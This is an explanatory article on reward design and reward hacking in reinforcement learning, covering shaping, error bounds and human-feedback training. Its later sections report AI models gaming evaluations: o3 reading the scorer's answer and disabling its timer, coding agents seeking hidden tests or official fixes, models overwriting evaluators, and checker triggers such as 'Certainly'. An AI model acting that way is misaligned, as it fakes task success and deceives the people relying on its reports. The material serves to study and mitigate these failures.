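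Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences. It compares the person's ranking of the options with their ranking by expected return. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In their example, a safe car journey has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one journey in ten then has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above a parked car, while most people would probably rather leave it parked. These four options make six pairs, and five are in the same order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

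In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time. However, the coefficients came from a ranking based on the same score that measured the agents' performance. An expert's ranking would contain mistakes, so a coefficient based on it would probably help less.

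In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a vehicle between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's choice from each pair, and the return each clip received under the participant's current weights. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards.

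Those five people's results had a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The comparison between such small groups is therefore fragile. Still, four out of five practitioners with advanced degrees wrote a reward that failed, even though the people in their group had adjusted their weights 50 times on average.

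### Training in one world and acting in another

An agent can train on the right reward and still behave badly if it trains in the wrong environment. For example, a chess program that trains against beginners can learn to set traps that work only against beginners. Training it against stronger opponents would solve the problem without changing the reward.

Sometimes, though, the reward itself works only in the training world. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers tend to think of particular scenarios and check that the reward leads to good behaviour in those. For example, a warehouse robot might train in an empty building with a reward for fast deliveries. The reward needs no penalty for knocking people over, because nobody is there. If the robot then trains with the same reward in a building full of people, it may get faster without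 becoming more careful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the training scenarios. In unfamiliar situations, where several goals would fit that evidence, it should choose a cautious plan. Their experiments suggest this can reduce harmful side effects.

Even if a designer knows in advance which environments the agent could face, there may be no single reward that suits all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that this happens for some tasks, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

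A mismatch in γ can also change the best policy, as it did in the corridor with an exit worth 0.2. A mismatch in D matters only if the agent has to do worse in some states to do better in others.

### When the agent doesn't reach the maximum

Booth and colleagues observe that a reward that exactly matches the goal of a task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so designers often replace them with denser ones, which may match the goal less well. In chess, for example, a reward for capturing pieces is easier to learn from than ±1 at the end of the game, but it no longer matches the goal of winning.

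If the agent can't reach the maximum, the ranking of the other policies matters too. In the driving example, never crashing earns the highest return, so the reward has the right optimal policy. But suppose the best policy the car can learn crashes on a fraction p of its journeys. Its expected return is 10(1 − p) − 50p, which is above 0 whenever p is less than 1/6. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one journey in seven should keep driving. Muslimani and colleagues argue for similar reasons that measures of reward alignment should cover more than the optimal policy, especially when an agent's performance during learning matters.

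### Wrong rewards with the right optimal policy

A reward can give the right behaviour without matching the goal exactly. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any transition function T, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes.

Other errors are harmless if they are too small to change the best action. At γ = 0.99, the correct path through the corridor is worth 0.99⁹ = 0.914 from the first cell and more from every later one. Even if every wrong exit gave a reward of 0.9 by mistake, continuing along the corridor would still be optimal, although the reward would be very misleading for an agent that had just started learning.

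At γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.1 from every reward made it best to leave the corridor at once, but the same change would be harmless in a continuing task. Over T steps, adding a constant c changes the return by

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), because the task never ends. In an episodic task, a positive constant favours policies that make the episode longer. For example, adding 2 to every reward in Mountain Car changes the usual −1 per step to +1. With γ near 1, the best policy then never reaches the goal.

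The same thing can happen in the corridor if the agent has a way to stay in it. Suppose a third action, available from the second cell onwards, moves the agent back one cell with a reward of 0. At γ = 0.99, the best policy is still to walk straight to the end. With c added to every reward, finishing from the tenth cell is worth 1 + c and wandering back and forth forever is worth 100c, so wandering is better if c is above 1/99 (about 0.0101).

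### A bonus for every step forward

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus only for good actions, as the experts in Booth and colleagues' study might have done. Each forward step, including the last, gives an extra 0.1. Moving forward is the best action in every cell, so no bonus goes to a wrong action. Finishing the corridor is now worth

0.1(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ = 0.956 + 0.914 ≈ 1.87

But an agent that shuttles forever between the first two cells gets the bonus on every other step, which is worth

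0.1(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

The agent can get an even higher return, 5.41, by walking to the tenth cell and then moving back and forth between it and the ninth, without ever taking the last step.

At γ = 0.9, the same bonus does no harm, because finishing has a return of 1.04 and shuttling between the first two cells has a return of 0.53. The best policy changes at about γ = 0.956, so a designer who tested the reward at γ = 0.9 would not see the fault until someone raised γ. The alignment coefficient could also fail to detect it unless the sample included a long run of shuttling. The reward ranks finishing, leaving from the fifth cell and leaving at once in a sensible order, with returns of 1.87, 0.39 and 0.

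Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Praise from a human trainer can produce similar loops.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then has the extra reward

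F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a run of T steps that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The step into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the step out of it subtracts γΦ(s₁). The same happens for every state between the first and the last, so the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose s₀, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the run never ends, the other term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the term is 0 as long as every terminal state has a potential of 0. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

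This argument works from any starting state, so each action value changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All action values in a state change by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. This holds even if the potential is a bad guess, although a bad guess can slow learning. But shaping can't correct a wrong reward, since it preserves the optimal policies of R whether or not they are task-optimal.

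In the corridor, let Φ rise by 0.1 per cell, from 0 in the first cell to 0.9 in the tenth, and be 0 in every terminal state. Moving from the first cell to the second now gives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, and moving back gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The loss comes one step later and is discounted by 0.99, so a round trip is worth 0.099 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0. Shuttling forever is therefore worth 0, and finishing is worth 0.914, as it was without shaping.

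The shuttle is worth 0 only because the first cell has a potential of 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. If every cell's potential were 0.5 higher, the shuttle would be worth −0.5 and finishing would be worth 0.414, so the difference would still be 0.914.

The discount factor in the formula also matters. With a simple +0.1 for each step forward and −0.1 for each step back, shuttling back and forth would be worth about 0.05, because each penalty is discounted by one more step than the bonus it is meant to cancel.

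Shaping also makes the task much easier to learn. With the step-back action available, an agent that chooses at random reaches the end once in 10,946 episodes. Now suppose an agent learns from the shaped rewards by Q-learning. Its estimates all start at 0, and it always picks an action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. The first time it steps forward from a cell, its estimate for that action becomes positive. If it leaves from any cell after the first, its estimate for leaving there becomes negative. It therefore fails at most once in each cell after the first, and only five or six times on average before it reaches the end.

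Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as initialising the Q-value estimates to the potentials. Agents trained in these two ways make the same updates, and under many rules for choosing actions they behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess at each state's value, which later experience can correct.

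The ideal potential would be V∗, the value of each state under best play. In the corridor, every correct action would then give 0 and every wrong action would immediately give a negative reward equal in size to the long-term reward it loses, so credit assignment would no longer be a problem. But a designer who knew V∗ would have nearly solved the task, so in practice designers estimate it. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, in which each step on a grid gives a reward of −1 and attempted moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of steps needed to get there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) constructs the potential with a model that processes images and text, and keeps improving it during training. The guarantee still holds when the potential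 changes over time.

Terminal states must have a potential of 0, which is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. Suppose the corridor's potential rises by 0.2 per cell, to 1.8 in the tenth. The designer sets the potential to 0 at the goal, but an episode that ends in failure keeps the potential of its last cell. Walking to the tenth cell and then taking the wrong exit is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 1.8 = 1.63, while reaching the goal is worth 0.914.

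Some researchers break this rule on purpose. If terminal states have zero potential, every failed run from the same start has the same total return, however close it came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore allows non-zero potentials in terminal states, which loses the guarantee but may speed up learning.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the guarantee also covers only comparisons between policies with the same D. In the corridor with the 0.1-per-cell potential, a successful run from the fifth cell has an unshaped return of 0.951, against 0.914 from the first. Shaping subtracts 0.4 from the run that starts in the fifth cell and nothing from the other, which reverses their order. The reversal doesn't affect what the agent should do, but it could mislead someone who compares recorded runs by their shaped returns.

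Ng and colleagues also showed that if the designer knows nothing about T or R, only extra rewards of their form are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from standard changes such as rescaling R. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular MDP, as the mistaken exit rewards of 0.9 were in the corridor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

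Later attempts to extend the method have sometimes lost the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that turns any Markov reward into potential-based shaping, using potentials that depend on the action and time as well as the state. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Their alternative reduces the extra reward to zero during training, so the agent eventually learns from R alone.

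## What small errors in the reward cost

Some wrong rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but designers who don't know where the errors are can't check whether theirs are among them. The damage can still be limited if every reward is nearly right. Let R be the true reward, which matches what the people who set the task want, and R̂ the proxy reward that the agent receives. Suppose that R and R̂ differ by at most ε for every state and action, and that T, γ and D are correct.

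Any single policy then has a similar expected return under both rewards. Its rewards differ by at most ε at each step, so its returns differ by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π∗ be the best policy under R and π̂ the best policy under R̂. Writing V for expected return under R and V̂ for expected return under R̂,

V(π∗) ≤ V̂(π∗) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher return than π̂ under the proxy, and the other two steps apply the bound for a single policy. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return.

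Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same argument for a more general result that also covers errors in T, which can change a policy's value far more than errors in the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, misplacing 1% of the probability at each step can change the value by nearly 50, out of a maximum of 100. If T is exact, their result reduces to the ε/(1 − γ) above.

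The factor of 2 in the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) cannot be reduced. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between an action with a true reward of 0.02 and one with a true reward of 0, and the proxy gives 0.01 for both. An agent that maximises the proxy can choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02/(1 − γ), exactly the bound for ε = 0.01. At γ = 0.99 this is a loss of 2, which would hardly matter in a continuing task where the right action earns 1 at every step, since the best return there is 100.

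### A waiting action that pays 0.01

In the corridor, the agent can earn the true reward of 1 only once. Suppose it can also wait in its current cell, which should give a reward of 0, but the proxy mistakenly gives 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0 under the proxy, while finishing from the first cell is worth 0.914. So the best policy under the proxy never leaves the first cell, and its true return is 0.

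The bound allows a loss of 2, more than twice the task's total value, so it guarantees nothing. Errors in the proxy reward can accumulate at every step, while the agent collects the true reward only once. For the bound to guarantee a loss of less than a tenth of the task's value, every reward would have to be accurate to within about 0.00046.

At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.1 and finishing is worth 0.387, so the best policy still walks to the end despite the error. Above about γ = 0.989, the best policy is to wait forever. A designer who raises γ to make a distant reward count for more therefore also makes small, repeated errors count for more.

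Even with a time limit, the loss can be large. If every episode stops after 50 steps, the bound at γ = 0.99 falls to 0.79. But if the state includes the time left, the best policy under the proxy waits for 40 steps and then reaches the goal on the last possible step. Each wait gives a reward of 0.01, and the delay reduces the discounted value of the final reward by slightly less than that. The agent's true return is 0.611 instead of 0.914.

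Even at γ = 0.9, the error is harmless only if the agent finds the best policy. A Q-learning agent can fail to find it if its estimates all start at 0 and it always picks the action with the highest estimate. The first time it waits, its estimate for waiting in that cell becomes positive. The other estimates there are almost certainly still 0, so the agent keeps waiting and never finds the real reward.

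### Almost every proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that any two reward functions, however little they differ, are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

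The idea of the proof is easiest to see if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose between the best policy and the worst one. (If the two rewards don't share a best and a worst policy, they are already hackable.) Any third policy has the same true return as some mixture of these two, say one that picks the best policy 60% of the time. If the third policy's proxy return instead matches that of the 70% mixture, then the 65% mixture is better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. To rule this out, the two percentages must agree for every policy, so the rewards must rank all policies alike.

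The full theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state and may choose actions at random. It assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and Markov rewards. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

A proxy reward can be unhackable if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. In an example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the robot must choose one of the eight possible sets of rooms, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the robot can clean each room with any probability, the same proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, while cleaning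 only the attic scores 1 under both, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

This standard is very strict because it covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no learner would come across. The corridor with the waiting error is hackable at γ = 0.9, because the proxy ranks waiting forever, which never succeeds, above choosing at random between moving on and leaving, which occasionally does. Yet an agent that maximises the proxy does what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A designer can still use a proxy that preserves the ranking of policies (a rescaled R, for example), restrict the policies available to the agent, or limit how hard the agent optimises.

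### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Limiting optimisation makes sense if the proxy is a good guide at first but becomes a bad one as optimisation continues. Goodhart's law describes this pattern, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains the pattern geometrically for MDPs.

Each policy has a count of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted by γ. These counts are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a convex shape with flat faces. A policy's expected return is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by the matching reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in this space in which the return rises fastest.

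Someone who wants to get as far north as possible walks north-east. In an open field, every step also takes them further north. Then they reach a wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. Following it eastwards still makes progress towards the north-east, but every step now takes them further south. In an MDP, north stands for the true reward, north-east for the proxy, and the wall for the boundary of what policies can do. Whether the true return falls depends on the angle between the two rewards and on the shape of the boundary.

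Karwowski and colleagues looked for the pattern in small grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs, using random pairs of reward functions and a series of proxies between each pair. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs with rewards that people write, because those aren't random. The drop was less severe for myopic agents, which give little weight to future rewards. This fits the bound, where a lower γ also means less damage.

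*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an earlier study, tested nine hand-written faulty rewards in four environments. Some gave the wrong weight to one part of the goal, such as commuting time relative to acceleration. Others measured the right thing in the wrong way or in only part of the environment. Training on the faulty reward lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of the nine the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its model became more capable.

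The geometry also suggests when to stop training if the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training is safe as long as the gain in proxy return, per unit of distance moved, is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. With θ = 45°, the walker should stop when its path would turn more than 45° away from north-east. Following the wall would turn it by 67.5°, so it stops at the wall.

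Stopping early prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The designer also has to know θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small.

### When the average error is small

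The 2ε/(1 − γ) bound requires the largest error to be small, but a designer who learns a reward function from data usually measures the average error on that data.

Suppose someone learns a reward for the corridor from recorded runs in which one step in 1,000 is a wait. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.01 for waiting. Its average error is 0.00001, but at γ = 0.99 the best policy under it still loses the entire reward. With fewer waits in the runs, the average error would be smaller but the loss would be the same. A low average error therefore can't guarantee a low loss unless the data cover everything the agent might do. If every action in every state makes up at least a thousandth of the data, the largest error is at most 1,000 times the average, and the bound applies again.

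*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem with rewards learned from people's preferences between answers. It treats such a reward as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and an irrelevant feature that happened to go with preferred answers. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, an answer without the feature that people accept 90% of the time scores 0.54, while an answer with the feature that they accept 50% of the time scores 0.70. Training therefore favours the worse answer. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

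Averages also hide weaknesses in existing reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of exploit. One model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs for one kind of exploit.

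A model can find such a weakness during training without anyone looking for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained on these scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then used their outputs to train new models, several of which became fixated on the creatures.

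### Staying near a trusted policy

Another way to limit optimisation is to keep the agent close to a trusted policy, one whose behaviour the designer already knows. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the trusted policy, but optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than that policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the trusted policy finishes the corridor half the time. With the waiting error, the agent never finishes at γ = 0.99, so it does worse than the trusted policy, but at γ = 0.9 it always finishes and does better.

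Keeping the new policy close to the trusted one limits the effect of errors in the proxy. Suppose the new policy may take each action in each state at most twice as often as the trusted policy does, again discounting later steps. The proxy's total error on the new policy's behaviour is then at most twice its total error on the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy walks the corridor and waits on one step in 1,000, the mistaken reward for waiting adds at most about 0.0002 to the new policy's return, so the new policy can gain almost nothing from it.

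But the same limit applies to the true reward. If the trusted policy acts at random and succeeds once in 1,024 episodes, the new policy can succeed at most twice in 1,024. In a task with sparse reward, staying close to the trusted policy is useful only if that policy is already fairly good.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers and reject right ones

A language model trained on right-or-wrong verdicts gets them from a checker (also called a verifier), usually a program or another language model. The checker can err by rewarding a wrong answer, a false acceptance, or by giving 0 to a right one, a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors in *Checking the Checkers*.

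Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer mostly make false rejections, such as failing to recognise 0.5 as 1/2. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as judges tend to make false acceptances, and some approve a response that consists of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one judge had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based program.

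If the errors are random, they may do surprisingly little harm. Let ρ₊ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. On average, a right answer earns 1 − ρ₋ and a wrong one earns ρ₊, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

J is 0.502 for the judge and 0.896 for the program. As long as J is positive, right answers earn more on average than wrong ones, and the best policy stays the same. If 40% of verdicts are flipped at random, ε is 0.4. When the whole answer counts as a single action, the bound allows a loss of 0.8, but an agent that maximises the expected reward loses nothing. It only needs more samples to detect the smaller difference in average reward between right and wrong answers.

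Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that comes close to this prediction. Lv's team flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is 0, the model learned nothing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the best validation reward stayed within two points of its level without noise when up to 15% of whole groups of answers were flipped, though flipping 10% of individual verdicts caused a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

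These results depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even on rewards that contain no information. When Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The cause is still in dispute, but the model may have seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Good scores under noisy rewards are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, at least for models that may have seen the test problems.

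Errors do much more damage if the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word or phrase. The table lists two of their results alongside experiments in which the model had no such trigger. The models and tasks differ between rows, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Error in the checker | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
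|---|---|---|
| Flips the reward for 40% of questions | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Rejects right answers in unexpected formats | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly" | 85.6% | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

An error rate measured before training may not show how common the error will become. If one wrong answer in 1,000 contains the trigger, the false-acceptance rate starts at 0.1%, but each of those answers earns a reward, so the model produces more like them. As with the waiting error, a mistake that is rare in the data becomes common once an agent optimises for it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore looks for a change during training, and counts a loophole as exploited when the share of wrong answers accepted through it rises at least five percentage points above its starting level and stays there for two measurements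 in a row.

Not every false acceptance grows like this. In a study by Zhang (2026), incomplete tests for a set of programming problems raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed performance on other tests. The number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, probably because the model had no general way to produce them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a false acceptance that occurred only half the time was not worth exploiting either.

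Both kinds of error do more harm when reward is sparse. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half the rewarded answers are wrong. If it instead accepts no wrong answers but rejects half the right ones, the share of 16-answer groups that contain any reward falls from 15% to about 8%, and the other groups provide no training signal for GRPO. In experiments by Rad and colleagues (2026) with J fixed at 0.3, models scored 16.0 on programming tasks when false rejections dominated and 14.6 when false acceptances did, compared with 20.8 without errors.

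False rejections are also easier to fix, since a second checker only has to check the answers that the first one rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) sends some of these rejected answers to a small language model to estimate how often the rule-based checker is wrong, then corrects the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report that this method gains 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

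Occasional use of a reliable checker only partly fixes false acceptances that a model can trigger. With a reliable checker on every tenth training step, the "Certainly" type of error delayed learning instead of halting it. Preventing a complete collapse took a reliable verdict every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point can also do harm, because random errors can then lower its final accuracy instead of just slowing its learning.

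### Models that attack the test

Some models go beyond exploiting a checker's mistakes and interfere with the checker itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives several examples involving OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that measured the running time.

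METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference, although the tasks were also harder. METR thinks its methods may have missed many cases.

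o3's answers suggest that it wasn't simply misunderstanding the task. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Asking in advance for honest work didn't solve the problem. On another task, according to MIRI, the model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could easily be chance.

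METR was testing o3, not training it, so these scores were not rewards. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned during training that such methods earn reward. Consistent with this explanation, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

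Newer models behave similarly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models difficult problems in software projects and removed the obvious ways to find the answers. Nearly every model tested still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, though the tests did not include OpenAI's GPT models. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, tried to recover deleted files and looked for hidden tests elsewhere on the computer. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, where an honest attempt is least likely to succeed. Wu and Tang (2026), whose experiments Gupta and Joshi describe, also found that models able to overwrite their own evaluator during training learned to do so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

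The scorer was also the target in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents were trying to do. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating.

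Better-protected scoring can reduce these attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that it cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% in a test of agents that use software tools, without reducing task success. Training a model directly against the behaviour is riskier. METR warns that if developers give a negative reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring code and then fixing them.

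## How a human trainer's signal differs

A reward function gives the same number for the same step every time, and that number reflects only what its designer included. A person watching an agent can judge each action by what it will probably lead to, but may judge badly or change their mind.

### Why a single signal can be enough

Knox and Stone base their case for human reinforcement on two premises:

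1. The trainer has a mental model of the long-term effects of the agent's behaviour, so approval or disapproval already takes those effects into account.
2. The only delay is the time the trainer needs to evaluate the behaviour and deliver the signal, for example by pressing a key.

A chess coach who sees the program leave its queen undefended on move 12 can disapprove within seconds, even if the game lasts another thirty moves. If every signal fully separates approved from disapproved behaviour and concerns something the agent did a moment ago, the agent has very little credit assignment left to do. It can treat the judgements as labels on its actions and learn from them by supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, express the same idea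 in MDP terms by saying that people give feedback on an action's return, not its reward.

A trainer's signals can carry more information than the return even when they are sparse. In the corridor, a trainer who correctly judged every action of a random agent would provide 1 bit per action, compared with 0.0056 bits from the return. If the trainer reacted to only one action in 25, chosen regardless of quality, the average would fall to 0.04 bits per action, still about seven times the figure for the return. If one in ten of those judgements were also wrong, the average would be 0.021 bits, nearly four times the figure for the return.

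Knox and Stone call the signal flawed because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They judge these flaws against the task's agreed performance measure. But someone teaching a household robot to tidy a room may have no measure beyond their own wishes. Their low standards then aren't a flaw, although pressing the wrong key still is.

### TAMER, an agent that predicts its trainer

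Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, turned this argument into a learning method, whose name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They remove the reward function from the MDP and assume that the trainer has an internal function H(s, a), which gives the reinforcement they would deliver for action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a), by repeating three steps:

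1. Collect the trainer's signal h, which is positive, negative or zero.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action that the trainer judged, and adjust the model to reduce it.
3. In the current state, predict the reinforcement for every available action and take the action with the highest prediction.

The agent doesn't learn from a zero, because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result.

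Knox and Stone used a linear model, which describes an action by a list of features f and predicts the weighted sum w·f. The adjustment is then

w ← w + α · (h − w·f) · f

In Tetris, falling pieces of four blocks pile up, and the player clears a row by filling it. Knox and Stone's agent chooses where each piece will land, and its features are the resulting changes in the board, such as changes in the number of covered holes and the height of the tallest column.

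Suppose all the weights start at 0, with α = 0.1. The agent makes a placement that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one, and the trainer responds with one key press, worth −1. The weight for holes becomes −0.2 and the weight for height becomes −0.1. For the next piece, the agent predicts −0.2 for a placement that adds one hole and −0.1 for one that adds one row of height, so it now prefers the second, although neither the agent nor the trainer has seen these placements before.

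The agent considers only the next signal, so its learning is myopic (γ = 0). The trainer has already weighed the long-term effects, and summing future signals would count them again. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that it would also take extra computation for no purpose, because H already defines a policy. Even an inaccurate model of H produces the same behaviour as H itself if it ranks the actions in each state in the same order.

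TAMER usually doesn't need random exploration either. When the agent repeats a bad action, the trainer keeps disapproving until the agent predicts less reinforcement for that action than for another, which it then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action or can't value it.

### Sharing one signal among several actions

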